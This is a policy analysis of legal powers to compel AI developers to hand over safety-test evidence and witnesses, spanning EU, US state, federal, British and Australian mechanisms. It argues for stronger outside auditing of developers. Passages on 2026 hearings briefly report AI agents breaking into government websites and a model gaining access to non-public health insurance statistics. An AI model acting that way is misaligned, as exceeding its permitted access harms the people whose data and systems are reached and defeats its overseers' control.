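Article 78 requires officials and anyone else involved in applying the Act to keep what they learn confidential, and it expressly protects trade secrets and source code. Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 lets officials search a company's offices, so they rely on the company to find the documents they request.

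Private assessors get their own promise of access in the EU's code of practice, which is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Signatories agree to give independent external evaluators "adequate access, information, time, and other resources". Kodama and Chen list what that may include where appropriate for the risk assessment:

- the model's internal activations, its probabilities for the next word, its chain of thought, and a version with few safeguards, as far as security allows
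- the system prompt, training data and earlier test results
- enough time before release, with at least twenty business days recommended
- enough computing power, staff and engineering help

This is a good list, and "prior results" would cover T-08. But "adequate" and "appropriate" leave the developer a lot of discretion. The developer also doesn't have to engage an outside evaluator for a new model that counts as similarly safe to an earlier one, or safer. An evaluator that thinks its access is inadequate can't enforce the code itself, but it can complain to the AI Office, which can then decide whether to use its own powers.

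A company that refuses to sign the code, as Meta did, must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The Commission warns in its guidelines that such companies may receive more requests for information and model access, because the AI Office will understand less about how they work. The prospect of more requests under Article 91 may be one of the better reasons to sign.

### California and New York

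California's SB 53, passed in 2025, relies on developers' own reports. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send that office "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of their models. Developers can redact trade secrets from what they publish, and the reports they send to the state are exempt from public records requests.

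*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on news reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. That seems right about SB 53 itself, but it leaves out the general power that California's Government Code gives the Attorney General to issue investigative subpoenas. The state could use one to get T-08. It would still need some reason to look, because a quarterly summary doesn't have to mention a test that the developer chose to disregard.

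State officials also have limited control over the law's definitions. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025), earlier drafts let the Attorney General make rules on them, but under the final version the Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature make changes.

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026) describe the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. They defend this approach by arguing that companies hold much of the expertise and that AI changes too quickly for detailed rules. They also think California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment, and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

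In practice, officials still have to take much more on trust than they can verify. An official with the documents that SB 53 requires can check whether a framework exists, whether it covers the listed topics, and whether a later report contradicts it. If the framework promises a test after extra training, the official can see whether the company reports having done one, but not how many times the company ran it or whether any run crossed the threshold. Some decisions that Ziosi and colleagues discuss, such as how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports, will affect how many contradictions officials can find, but even the most detailed framework won't give them the test transcripts.

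California passed two more laws in September 2026, both concerning auditors. SB 813 creates a category of state-designated auditors called independent verification organisations (IVOs). The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) sets out how the state should judge their expertise and independence, but gives the auditors no right to see anything. Nor does it require any developer "to engage an IVO or to undergo a covered AI audit". A company that has had an audit can point to it if somebody sues over harm from its system, because the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". This gives developers a reason to commission an audit, and perhaps to prefer a lenient one.

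AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) describes independence rules that, among other things, bar an auditor from reviewing its own earlier work or assigning anyone who, within the past twelve months, had material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit. Audit reports must describe the audit's limitations, and auditors must keep the reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. The duties Mondaq describes fall on the auditor, so a developer could still keep T-08 out of an audit by contract.

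California may go further. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the agency in charge of these laws to recommend by 16 November whether to place verification organisations on site at frontier developers, and whether those organisations should independently verify the companies' frameworks and risk assessments.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Kodama and Chen describe it as quite similar to SB 53, except that frameworks must be more detailed and developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. The Act doesn't require an independent audit either.

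### The Illinois audit

Illinois went further than both in July 2026 with SB 315, which requires an annual third-party audit. This requirement has "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The thresholds are again 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue.

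Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor "shall be granted access to all materials reasonably necessary" to carry out the audit, including "all unredacted versions of materials published pursuant to this Act". No other American law discussed here gives a private assessor this right.

The auditor has to assess whether the developer complied with the Act's section on safety frameworks, so what is "reasonably necessary" depends on what that section requires. If the developer's framework commits it to test each model after extra training and to add safeguards if the result crosses a threshold, the auditor needs T-08 to check whether the developer did so. If the framework mentions only ordinary prompting, the auditor has a weaker claim to T-08. But the same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk,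 and an auditor could argue that checking a statement such as "the model performed below our danger threshold" requires the tests that might contradict it. That argument seems strong to an outsider, though no court has considered it.

The Act does not define "materials". Test results and internal memos surely count, but it is less clear whether the model itself does. The Act also gives no express right to run new tests or interview staff, so an auditor who found T-08 in the files might be unable to repeat it.

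Developers may also require the auditor to read materials on their premises and may impose "restrictions on note taking, copying, retaining, or removing materials". Used sparingly, these are normal precautions for dangerous or valuable information. But an auditor who can't take notes will struggle to compare a March transcript with a June memo, and may be unable to show later what evidence supported a conclusion. Under California's AB 1405, auditors are expected to keep supporting documents for ten years, which a developer's security rules may make difficult for an auditor working under both laws.

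The Act's enforcement section doesn't list refusing an auditor access as a separate violation. It does penalise a developer that fails to have an independent audit "as required", and the Attorney General could argue that an audit without the necessary materials doesn't meet that requirement. Only the Attorney General can bring such a case, so an auditor who is refused access has to persuade the Attorney General to act. The Act doesn't require the auditor to report refusals to anyone, although the audit report must describe the nature of the information reviewed.

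The state sees less than the auditor. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send it to the Attorney General and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency. If either asks for the report, the developer only has to provide a redacted version. Yet the Act also exempts any unredacted copy in the state's possession from freedom of information requests, so the legislature evidently expected officials to have one sometimes. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward, so the Attorney General could probably get it in a lawsuit.

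The largest limitation is that this is a compliance audit, so a developer can pass by following a weak framework. For the biological-weapons claim, the auditor might confirm that the company ran every test it had promised without judging whether those tests could reveal the danger.

### Federal agencies and Congress

No American federal statute gives an agency a power over frontier models comparable to the one in Article 92. The nearest substitute is the power of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces laws against deceptive and unfair business practices, to issue a civil investigative demand. The demand works much like a subpoena and can cover documents, written answers and testimony about a suspected violation. A company can petition the FTC to narrow or withdraw the demand. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

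The FTC can also order companies to file special reports under section 6(b) of its founding statute, even if it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing. In 2024 it used this power to ask Anthropic, OpenAI and three large technology companies about their investments and partnerships. A similar order would be useful for comparing several developers' testing records, since each would have to answer the same questions.

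The FTC can use either power only in connection with its own work. If a developer held T-08 but told customers its model had passed every bioweapons test, that claim would provide the connection, and the FTC could then ask for the test itself. On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Such an investigation can begin with voluntary questions, so its existence doesn't show what the companies have had to produce.

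Material that companies produce under compulsion is exempt from freedom of information requests, but the FTC can't use that exemption to withhold it from Congress. Private auditors don't have these investigative powers, but they can become involved later if the FTC settles a case. The 2019 privacy order against Facebook required the company to use an outside assessor approved by the FTC. The assessor had to rely mainly on its own fact-gathering and testing, not on management's assurances. A similar order against an AI developer could give an assessor better access than most of the voluntary agreements do, but only after the FTC had found grounds for a complaint.

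Congress asks for documents in two quite different ways, which news reports often confuse. The first is a letter, which any member can send. Senator Blumenthal sent Sam Altman questions about the Hugging Face investigation this way, and OpenAI had no legal duty to answer. Companies usually reply, because ignoring a senator is bad publicity and might provoke a stronger demand, but they choose what to attach.

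A congressional committee can issue a subpoena, as can its chair where the committee's rules allow, and the recipient must comply. The committee needs a legitimate legislative purpose, which is easy to show while Congress is considering AI laws. A member of the minority party, as Blumenthal was in 2026, normally needs help from the majority to get a subpoena issued. If a company resists, enforcing the subpoena may take a vote of the whole chamber and then months in court.

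Developers have more reason to worry about confidentiality here than anywhere else. A committee decides for itself whether to keep a document private, and the Constitution protects members from being sued over what they reveal in official proceedings. A committee that subpoenaed the T-08 transcripts would be wise to send cleared staff to read them at the company instead of taking copies.

### Why civil discovery arrives late

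A lawsuit can provide access to more of a company's files than most regulators can get. Under Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, one side can require the other to let it "inspect, copy, test, or sample" relevant documents, data and objects. The right extends to a party's representative, so a private expert could in principle test a model on a plaintiff's behalf. A judge can protect trade secrets with an order that limits who sees them.

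Discovery usually comes long after the release decision, because somebody must usually suffer harm before anyone can sue. The claim must then describe facts specific enough to survive a motion to dismiss, and some judges pause discovery while they consider that motion. If a developer released a model in July 2026 and an attacker misused it the following January, the victims might file a claim in summer 2027 and begin exchanging documents in 2028. By then the release decision would be about two years old, and the developer might have retired the model.

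*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, by Cen, Ismael and Zheng, examines how companies and public bodies resist requests for evidence about automated systems. It finds that many cases settle or end before a court reaches the substance. Evidence holders argue that the other side hasn't shown why it needs access, and that secrecy or cost should prevent disclosure. Together, these arguments create what the paper calls a "Catch-22", because the claimant needs the records to show why they matter.

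Two American criminal cases about TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence, show how much access to source code can depend on luck. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California court refused to let a defendant see the code, reasoning that patents and published articles already explained the method. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey court allowed access. The defence could point to an audit of FST, a different program based on the same method. That audit had found a design choice that the documentation did not reveal and that was later shown to overstate the likelihood of guilt. The New Jersey court also noticed that TrueAllele's own developer had written six of the seven validation studies that were supposed to make independent testing unnecessary.

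The defendant in *Pickett* succeeded partly because someone had already opened a similar program to inspection. A person suing over an AI model would have a similar advantage if another developer had published its own version of T-08. Otherwise, a judge might well accept the published safety report as sufficient.

Cen and colleagues draw on cases about DNA software, sentencing and immigration, none of which involved a system closely resembling a frontier model. Their warning probably still applies, since frontier developers control at least as much of the evidence. They identify seven things claimants may lack: access to models, data, documentation and logs, as well as expertise, computing power and infrastructure. A court order for a model's weights would be of little use to a claimant who couldn't afford to run the model.

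They also point out that one form of access can often replace another, so judges have an alternative when a developer objects to one form. A developer that refuses to release its weights could let the claimant's expert run the bioweapon questions on the developer's machines. This protects the trade secret and still produces a result that the developer did not choose.

### The dispute over a right of access for auditors

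Supporters of outside auditing think that developers should not be the only judges of their own work. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that "we cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Her argument supports a right of access more strongly than it supports the law she wrote, because a registered auditor who sees only what the developer selects cannot assess any unfavourable evidence the developer leaves out.

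Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups, told Illinois legislators that audits were an "expensive requirement" for companies with few lawyers or none, as Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) reports. This objection is hard to reconcile with the Illinois Act's scope, which is limited to companies with revenue above $500 million. His stronger concern was that each state would add its own requirements and undermine the single national standard companies want. The Act partly addresses this by letting developers comply through a federal regime instead, provided that it includes an equivalent audit.

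Cost is a more serious problem for auditors. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news article reposted by the California State Senate, reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of API credits. That is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that Illinois covers, but few research nonprofits could easily afford it. OpenAI provided the credits for free, and the investigators used a model from the same family as the one involved in the attack. A right to read materials won't make an auditor independent if the auditor still needs the developer's goodwill to process them.

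Fear of leaks influenced the Illinois law. According to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*, amendments made in response to concerns from Anthropic and others clarified how auditors must protect proprietary information. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the bill. A statute that compels access does create a risk of leaks, because a developer can no longer avoid an auditor with poor security by refusing all audits. Under the Illinois Act, though, the developer still picks the audit firm and sets the security rules, so it keeps most of the protection it would have under a contract.

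Other critics doubt that auditors are ready. TechNet, a technology industry group, told Illinois legislators that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI, objected that California's SB 813 sets no minimum experience for auditors and does not require anybody to validate their methods, while the state's designation would make them look credible to courts and customers. It also feared that voluntary audits would become expected in practice, because a company without one might look careless in court.

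Daniel Didech, the sponsor in the Illinois House, replied that specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work. Both sides may be right about different parts of the work. An accounting firm can check whether a company followed its own procedures and whether its register matches its computing bills. Far fewer people can judge whether extra training was a serious attempt to bring out a hidden ability.

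The shortage of specialists also raises the risk of regulatory capture, in which those who oversee an industry come to serve its interests. The same small group may advise the state, audit the companies and work for them in turn, so an auditor may be reviewing the work of a future employer. For example, by the time the Carnegie report came out, one of its writers had joined Anthropic, one of its advisers had joined OpenAI, and another writer had joined the California office that receives incident reports. None of these moves is improper, and the state needs expert staff.

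Illinois forbids auditors and developers from having financial interests in each other and bans payment that depends on the audit's result, but the developer still chooses the auditor every year. California has addressed auditors' competence and conflicts of interest in more detail but, unlike Illinois, has given them no right of access.

The case for a statutory right seems stronger than the case against it. The leak and competence objections are reasons to choose auditors carefully, and the FTC's Facebook order and Article 92 both show how a public body can do that. A good statute would let the regulator approve the auditor, cover the model as well as the documents, require the auditor to report any refusal, and have the unredacted report sent to a cleared official. It should also state that its requirements are a minimum, because some developers now give selected assessors more access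 than Illinois will require and could otherwise cut it back to what the law requires.

### The powers compared

| Regime | Who can ask, and whom | For what | Confidentiality | Does the power pass to a private assessor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 91 | The Commission, from developers of general-purpose models | Documentation and any information needed to assess compliance | Officials must protect trade secrets and source code | No |
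| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission, from the same companies | Access to the model, including source code | As for Article 91 | Yes, to experts the Commission appoints |
| EU code of practice | External evaluators, from signatories | "Adequate" access, information, time and resources | Security limits and the parties' agreement | The evaluator gets a promise of access but can't enforce it |
| California SB 53 | The state, from large frontier developers | Frameworks, incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments | Developers can redact published documents; reports to the state are exempt from records requests | No |
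| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody; audits are voluntary | Whatever the contract allows | Set by contract | No |
| New York RAISE Act | The state, from large frontier developers | Much as in California, with fuller frameworks and faster incident reports | Broadly as in California | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | The auditor, from the large frontier developer that hired it | "All materials reasonably necessary" for the audit | The developer can limit notes and copies; the state gets a redacted report | Yes, from 2028 |
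| FTC | The agency, from companies under its jurisdiction | Documents, answers and testimony, or special reports | Compelled material is exempt from records requests, but Congress can obtain it | Only if an order against a company requires an assessor |
| Letter from Congress | Any member, from anyone | Whatever the company agrees to provide | Whatever the company can negotiate | No |
| Congressional subpoena | A committee or its chair, from anyone within US jurisdiction | Records that serve a legislative purpose | The committee decides | No |
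| Civil discovery | A party to a lawsuit, from the other side and, by subpoena, from others | Relevant records, and sometimes testing | The court can issue a protective order | Yes, to a party's expert, within the court's limits |

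## Witnesses whom the developer cannot compel

An official with the right powers could demand the grading sheets for T-08. If the sheets don't record why one answer counted as dangerous and a similar one didn't, someone has to ask the contractor who graded the answers, and that contractor left in April.

A developer can tell its current employees to attend an interview and can discipline those who refuse. It has no such authority over former employees. A contractor's staff answer to the contractor, and some may have left by the time of the review. An independent expert, such as a university biologist who has studied the risk under review, has no obligation to the developer. Outside a legal proceeding, the developer can only ask these people to help.

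It is hard to write a fair rule for witnesses whom the developer cannot compel. If a review required the developer to produce for questioning everyone who led a test cited in its safety case, a former engineer who declined to talk could block the release, and so could a competitor that had hired her. But if the rule excused the developer whenever a witness had left, the developer could keep inconvenient witnesses from being questioned. It could let a contract lapse a month early and then say, truthfully, that the person was no longer available.

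Staff also leave too often for one person's absence to mean much by itself. If 15% of staff leave each year (a rate chosen for illustration) and a safety case cites twenty tests, each with a different lead, then on average three of the leads will have left a year later, and the chance that all twenty are still there is 0.85²⁰, or about 4%.

A workable rule would therefore require from the developer only what it controls, and leave compulsion to someone with legal power over the witness.

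### American courts

In American federal courts, Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers subpoenas, including those to people outside the lawsuit. Since 2013, the court hearing the case has issued them, and lawyers can serve them anywhere in the country, as the law firm Wiley explained in *Subpoena Procedures Amended by Recent Changes to the Federal Rules* (2013).

However, a subpoena can require attendance only within 100 miles of where the person lives, works or regularly does business in person, according to the text of the rule published by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois. Parties and their officers can be required to attend anywhere in that state, as can trial witnesses who would not face substantial expense.

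If the contractor who graded T-08 had moved to Denver, a court in San Francisco could not make them come to California. But lawyers could question them under oath at a deposition in Denver and play the recording at trial, so distance within the United States is mostly an inconvenience. The larger obstacle is that lawyers can compel this testimony only if someone has filed a lawsuit.

Rule 45 also protects experts whom neither side has hired. According to Crushendo's study guide *Rule 45*, a court may cancel or modify a subpoena that would require such an expert to disclose an opinion, if the opinion doesn't describe specific events in the dispute and comes from a study that no party requested. OpenJurist's *28 USC Appendix Rule 45*, an older copy of the rule, shows that the court can still order the expert to appear if the side that wants the evidence has a substantial need for it and ensures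 that the expert receives reasonable compensation.

The university biologist could use this protection if a litigant wanted her opinion of the developer's bioweapon tests. The contractor probably couldn't, having seen the events and done the grading at the developer's request. A safety review should make the same distinction, because another biologist can read the transcripts and give an opinion, but only the people who were there can explain why the trial with twenty novices stopped after six.

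Litigants can also question the company itself. Under Rule 30(b)(6), a company must choose someone to testify on its behalf about listed topics, and that person must give the information "known or reasonably available to the organization". If the employee who ran a test has left, the company's witness would have to study the files and might have to contact the former employee. The resulting account is second-hand, but not having been involved in the test doesn't excuse the witness from answering.

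### Arbitrators, nuclear boards and Congress

Section 7 of the Federal Arbitration Act lets arbitrators summon "any person" as a witness, and a federal court can enforce the summons. Several appeals courts have read this to mean that the witness must appear before the arbitrators, so the parties can't use the summons to question people in advance.

A developer and an assessor could agree to send disputes about access to arbitration, and the arbitrator might then summon a former employee who knew what the developer had withheld. Calling the whole review an arbitration probably wouldn't provide the same power to summon witnesses, because arbitrators settle disputes between parties to an agreement and a safety review may not involve a dispute.

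The nuclear rules are a better model. Under eCFR's *§ 2.702 Subpoenas*, any party to one of the NRC's more formal licensing hearings can apply for a subpoena, and the presiding officer may require that party to show that the evidence is generally relevant. This low threshold would suit a safety review, because an assessor can't say precisely what a witness knows before speaking to them. The officer can also consider whether the request is reasonable in scope, under eCFR's *§ 2.319 Power of the presiding officer*.

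An opponent of a reactor could use this rule to question a dissenting engineer who had changed jobs, but only if the opponent knew the engineer existed.

The NRC will go to court, for good cause, to enforce a subpoena "issued to a party" (FindLaw, *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.2.702 Subpoenas*). That phrase probably means a subpoena that a party obtained, but its literal wording excludes subpoenas to witnesses who are not parties, such as a developer's former engineer. A rule for AI reviews should state that subpoenas are enforceable against any witness.

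In the NRC's oral hearings on licence transfers, participants can't obtain subpoenas, and only the presiding officer asks questions (eCFR). The officer may accept written testimony from somebody who can't appear and ask that person to respond to questions. An AI review could copy this inexpensive procedure without new legislation, but it would work only if the witness were willing to reply.

A congressional committee can subpoena a witness anywhere in the United States, without Rule 45's 100-mile limit. A witness can still refuse to give answers that might incriminate them. As of August 2026, The Next Web had counted several letters from lawmakers about the summer's AI incidents, but no hearings or subpoenas. One of the letters, from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), asked the Speaker of the House to arrange open hearings with the chief executives of the largest AI companies. Chief executives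 can answer for company policy, but they are unlikely to know how a particular test was graded.

### British public inquiries

Section 21 of Britain's *Inquiries Act 2005* lets the chair of a statutory inquiry require a person, by notice, to attend, give evidence or produce documents. Failing to comply without a reasonable excuse is an offence, according to 5 Essex Chambers' *Disclosure to the public inquiry*. The recipient can ask the chair to withdraw the notice on the grounds that they cannot comply or that the demand is unreasonable.

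The law firm Kingsley Napley, which sets out those grounds, also describes a witness who attended but would not answer. Johnny Mercer, then a government minister, faced possible jail after repeatedly refusing to give an inquiry the names of people who had told him about alleged unlawful killings by British forces in Afghanistan.

The official notes to the *Inquiries Act 2005* say that inquiries usually ask for evidence informally before using their power to compel it, and that the vast majority of people comply. The notes also cover the case of a willing witness who wants a formal notice because speaking might otherwise breach a duty of confidentiality. A former employee of an AI developer could easily be in that position, so an assessor shouldn't assume that someone who asks for a formal notice is hostile.

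Some witnesses deserve protection from compulsion. The Lampard Inquiry, which is examining the deaths of mental health patients in Essex, explains in its *Note on the Chair’s Decision regarding Section 21* when its chair will not use her powers of compulsion. A body that reviews AI systems could publish a similar policy, and might promise not to compel the volunteers in a novice trial if the records already contain the information it needs.

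The main limitation is political, because a minister has to set up the inquiry. An assessor who wants to question just one former test lead can't start an inquiry.

### Witnesses abroad

Frontier developers have staff in several countries, and employees who leave often return to their home countries or move abroad. If a witness is an American citizen or resident, 28 USC 1783 lets a US court subpoena them while they are abroad. In a civil case, the court must find that the testimony is necessary in the interest of justice and that it can't get the testimony in usable form without a personal appearance.

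For other witnesses abroad, the court normally has to ask the authorities in their country for help. The Hague Evidence Convention sets out a procedure for these requests between member countries, but it often takes months, and the foreign court may narrow the questions.

Another American statute, 28 USC 1782, works in the opposite direction. It lets a federal court order someone who lives or is found in its district to testify for a proceeding before a foreign or international tribunal. It has several limits:

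- It can't help an American reviewer question a former employee in Paris.
- The tribunal must be a governmental or intergovernmental body. In *ZF Automotive v. Luxshare* (2022), the Supreme Court excluded private commercial arbitration, and a private safety review would surely fail the same test.
- The court can't force a witness to disclose legally privileged information.
- The court can refuse a request that meets every requirement, for example because it is too intrusive or the foreign tribunal doesn't want the evidence.

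The refusal power mattered in *Intel v. AMD* (2004). AMD wanted Intel's documents for a complaint it had made to the European Commission. The Supreme Court held that the Commission could count as a tribunal, but the Commission opposed the request, and the lower court then refused it.

The Commission's powers under the AI Act to request information and evaluate models apply to the developer, not to an engineer who has left. If the Commission were investigating a developer and needed evidence from a former engineer in San Francisco, it could ask the federal court there to order her to testify. It would have a respectable argument under *Intel*, though a judge would have to decide whether the AI Office's process is close enough to the competition process in that case.

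British inquiries have the same difficulty with witnesses overseas. When the Grenfell Tower Inquiry investigated the London fire that killed 72 people, several current and former employees of Arconic, whose French subsidiary made the tower's cladding panels, refused to attend. They lived outside Britain and cited a French law that restricts giving evidence to foreign authorities. The inquiry could not compel them, so its lawyers went through the witnesses' emails and other documents in public instead. The emails were revealing, but the inquiry could not ask the witnesses what they had meant.

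### Who was compelled in three recent cases

*Musk v. OpenAI*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins, went to trial in California in spring 2026. The jury heard recorded depositions from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, and from two former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former director, testified in person. OpenAI could not have ordered any of them to speak to a reviewer, but the court could compel their evidence. Their testimony doesn't show how reluctant they were, because lawyers often agree the time and terms with witnesses who know they could otherwise be subpoenaed.

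According to press reports of the trial, Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's lawyers saw no need for a new model to go before the company's internal safety board. A safety reviewer would have wanted to know this before the model's release, but it came out well over a year after Murati had left OpenAI, in a lawsuit about the company's structure.

Covington's *New York City Council Poised to Reinvigorate Investigative Authorities* (2026) explains that the city's charter allows the council and its committees to compel sworn testimony on matters relating to the city. Meta agreed to attend the council's AI hearing on 5 October 2026, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed only after the council threatened them with subpoenas, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’* (2026). SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, stayed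 away despite a subpoena and testified on 16 October after city officials threatened to ask a judge to enforce it, as CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX to testify at NYC Council meeting on AI safety* reports.

The three former employees appear to have come willingly: Jacob Coxon of Anthropic, Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI and Alex Turner of Google DeepMind. Julie Menin, the council's speaker, said she was "pleased" to have the whistleblowers take part, and invited other current and former staff to come forward publicly or in confidence (Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*). All three testified under oath, according to EFE's *SpaceX testifica ante el Concejo Municipal de Nueva York*.

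Witnesses who volunteer are valuable but unrepresentative. Former staff who left because they were alarmed have a strong reason to testify, while those who thought the tests were sound and left for a better salary have almost none. An assessor who hears only from volunteers may get an overly negative account from former staff and an overly positive one from the company. Choosing witnesses from the evidence register, based on which tests matter most, would help with both problems.

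The companies' witnesses did not always answer. A councillor asked about researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, allegedly for sharing information about rogue agents. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, replied that she had not been involved and did not know whether that was the reason (Dugan, *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees*). At the later hearing, SpaceX's representative avoided questions about the dismissal of Devin Kim, whose testimony contradicted the company's account of its safety practices (EFE, *Nueva York considera "inaceptables" las explicaciones de SpaceX*). A subpoena that names only the company lets it choose a witness who doesn't know the answer. Reviewers should either name the person or require the company to prepare its witness, as Rule 30(b)(6) does.

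In Australia, two parliamentary inquiries wanted to hear from OpenAI after its agents broke into government websites. A Senate inquiry sent Altman and Amodei written requests to attend a hearing on 1 October (AsiaOne, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe*, 2026). Both declined that date, but Anthropic asked for another (Stan, *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia’s Senate inquiry on AI*, 2026).

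OpenAI did attend a separate joint committee's hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Altman declined to go, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, flew from the United States and apologised. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, reports that OpenAI learned in August that a model had in June gained access to non-public health insurance statistics. It told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address.

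Kwon appeared voluntarily, although refusing would have been politically damaging. He was senior enough to promise changes. The committee might have learned more about why the company waited from the staff who discovered the breach, but it would have had great difficulty enforcing a summons against someone in California.

### What the developer can be asked to do

A developer can't guarantee that a former employee will talk, but it can remove nearly every obstacle of its own making. A review should require it to do four things:

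1. **Name the person.** The evidence register should already do this. If privacy law prevents the developer from sharing an address, it should forward the assessor's letter and confirm that it arrived.
2. **Release them from confidentiality.** The developer should send a signed letter that covers the review and names who may hear the evidence. The assessor should write the standard wording, because a vague letter will make a cautious witness consult a lawyer and then say nothing.
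3. **Hand over their work records.** The assessor needs the records to prepare questions, and the witness needs to read them too. Few people can remember in July why they rejected a prompt in March.
4. **Pay their expenses.** These should include travel, a lawyer's advice and lost working time, at rates fixed before anyone knows what the witness will say. The money should go through the assessor or a separate fund so that the witness doesn't have to send an invoice to a company they may be about to criticise.

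The assessor should choose the witnesses, invite them and record who refuses. A public body should issue any subpoena, at the assessor's request and on a simple showing of relevance. The developer has met its duty if it does its four tasks and the witness still refuses, but not if the release letter arrives two days before the decision.

The developer's contract with each contractor should require the contractor to keep a list of who did the work, release its staff from its own confidentiality rules, and forward the assessor's letters to staff who have left. The developer should include these terms before work begins, because a contractor that has already finished and been paid has little reason to agree to them.

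A confidentiality release can't free a witness to disclose a new employer's secrets, and it won't reassure someone who fears retaliation or has signed a separate non-disparagement agreement.

### Substitutes for live questioning

Some witnesses will still refuse, and others will be ill, abroad or impossible to find. The usual substitutes differ in what they preserve.

| Substitute | What it provides | What the assessor loses without questioning |
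|---|---|---|
| Cooperation clause | A promise, made while employed or on leaving, to help with later reviews | Everything, if the person breaks the promise |
| Recorded exit interview | An account from when memories are fresh | Answers to questions that arise only after the safety case exists |
| Sworn statement | A fixed account that the witness has signed | Follow-up questions, and any sign of which words a lawyer chose |
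| Expert appointed by the reviewer | An independent opinion on the same evidence | Knowledge of what happened during the test |

A cooperation clause is useful only if its wording covers the review. Companies normally write these clauses to get help with their own lawsuits, so a former employee may have to assist the company and its lawyers but not an outside assessor. Under a better clause, the employee would promise to give the assessor a private interview. Even then, a court is more likely to award damages for a broken promise than to order the interview, and a developer that sued a reluctant witness would frighten the others. The clause is therefore useful mainly for making clear what is expected of people who are willing to help.

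Exit interviews suit AI development because staff move often and tests leave incomplete records. A developer could record an hour-long interview with every departing test lead, asking which runs they stopped, which results surprised them and who else an assessor should speak to. Somebody outside the lead's management chain should ask the questions, and an assessor should hold a copy of the recording. But a departing lead may still be waiting for a bonus or a reference, and may be more candid a year later.

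A sworn statement is often no stronger than an interview. Somebody who lies under oath in an official proceeding risks prosecution for perjury, but somebody who gives a false statement to a private assessor may not. A bigger problem is that a statement doesn't let the assessor ask follow-up questions on the spot, such as the one from METR that led Anthropic to correct its answer about training. Assessors who have to accept a sworn statement should at least send written questions afterwards, as the NRC's officers can.

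Courts can appoint their own experts under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence if the experts agree to serve, and both sides can then question them. If the leading specialist on a subject declines to take part in a safety review, the review could likewise appoint another, who can usually analyse the same transcripts. But it can't replace a missing eyewitness this way.

### A test lead who has left

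Suppose the safety case relies on test T-07, in which the model answered 41% of the bioweapon questions correctly, below the danger threshold of 50%. The engineer who led the test left on 8 May and now works for another company in Seattle. On the timetable used earlier, the disclosure package arrives on 8 June and the decision is due on 23 July.

The assessors can check the 41% against the transcripts, but they can't tell how the engineer chose her prompt. If she tried several prompts on a small sample and kept the one with the lowest score, the result is far less reassuring. A few dozen trial questions would be easy to miss in the computing records.

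On 9 June, the developer forwards her the assessors' invitation with a signed release and a link to her old files. She agrees to a call on 22 June, without anyone from the developer present. She says she tried two other prompts on fifty questions each and chose the prompt that produced the tidiest answers. She thinks one of the others scored higher, but doesn't remember by how much. The assessors ask for those runs, and the developer finds them in a folder that nobody had entered in the register. Without the call, which took perhaps an hour, the assessors would not have known to ask for them.

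If she doesn't reply, the assessors ask a public body for a subpoena on 23 June. If it acts at once and gives her two weeks' notice, she could testify around 8 July. If she contests the subpoena, a court might not rule before the decision date. The assessors may also have no public body to ask, unless they can persuade the Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general to open an investigation.

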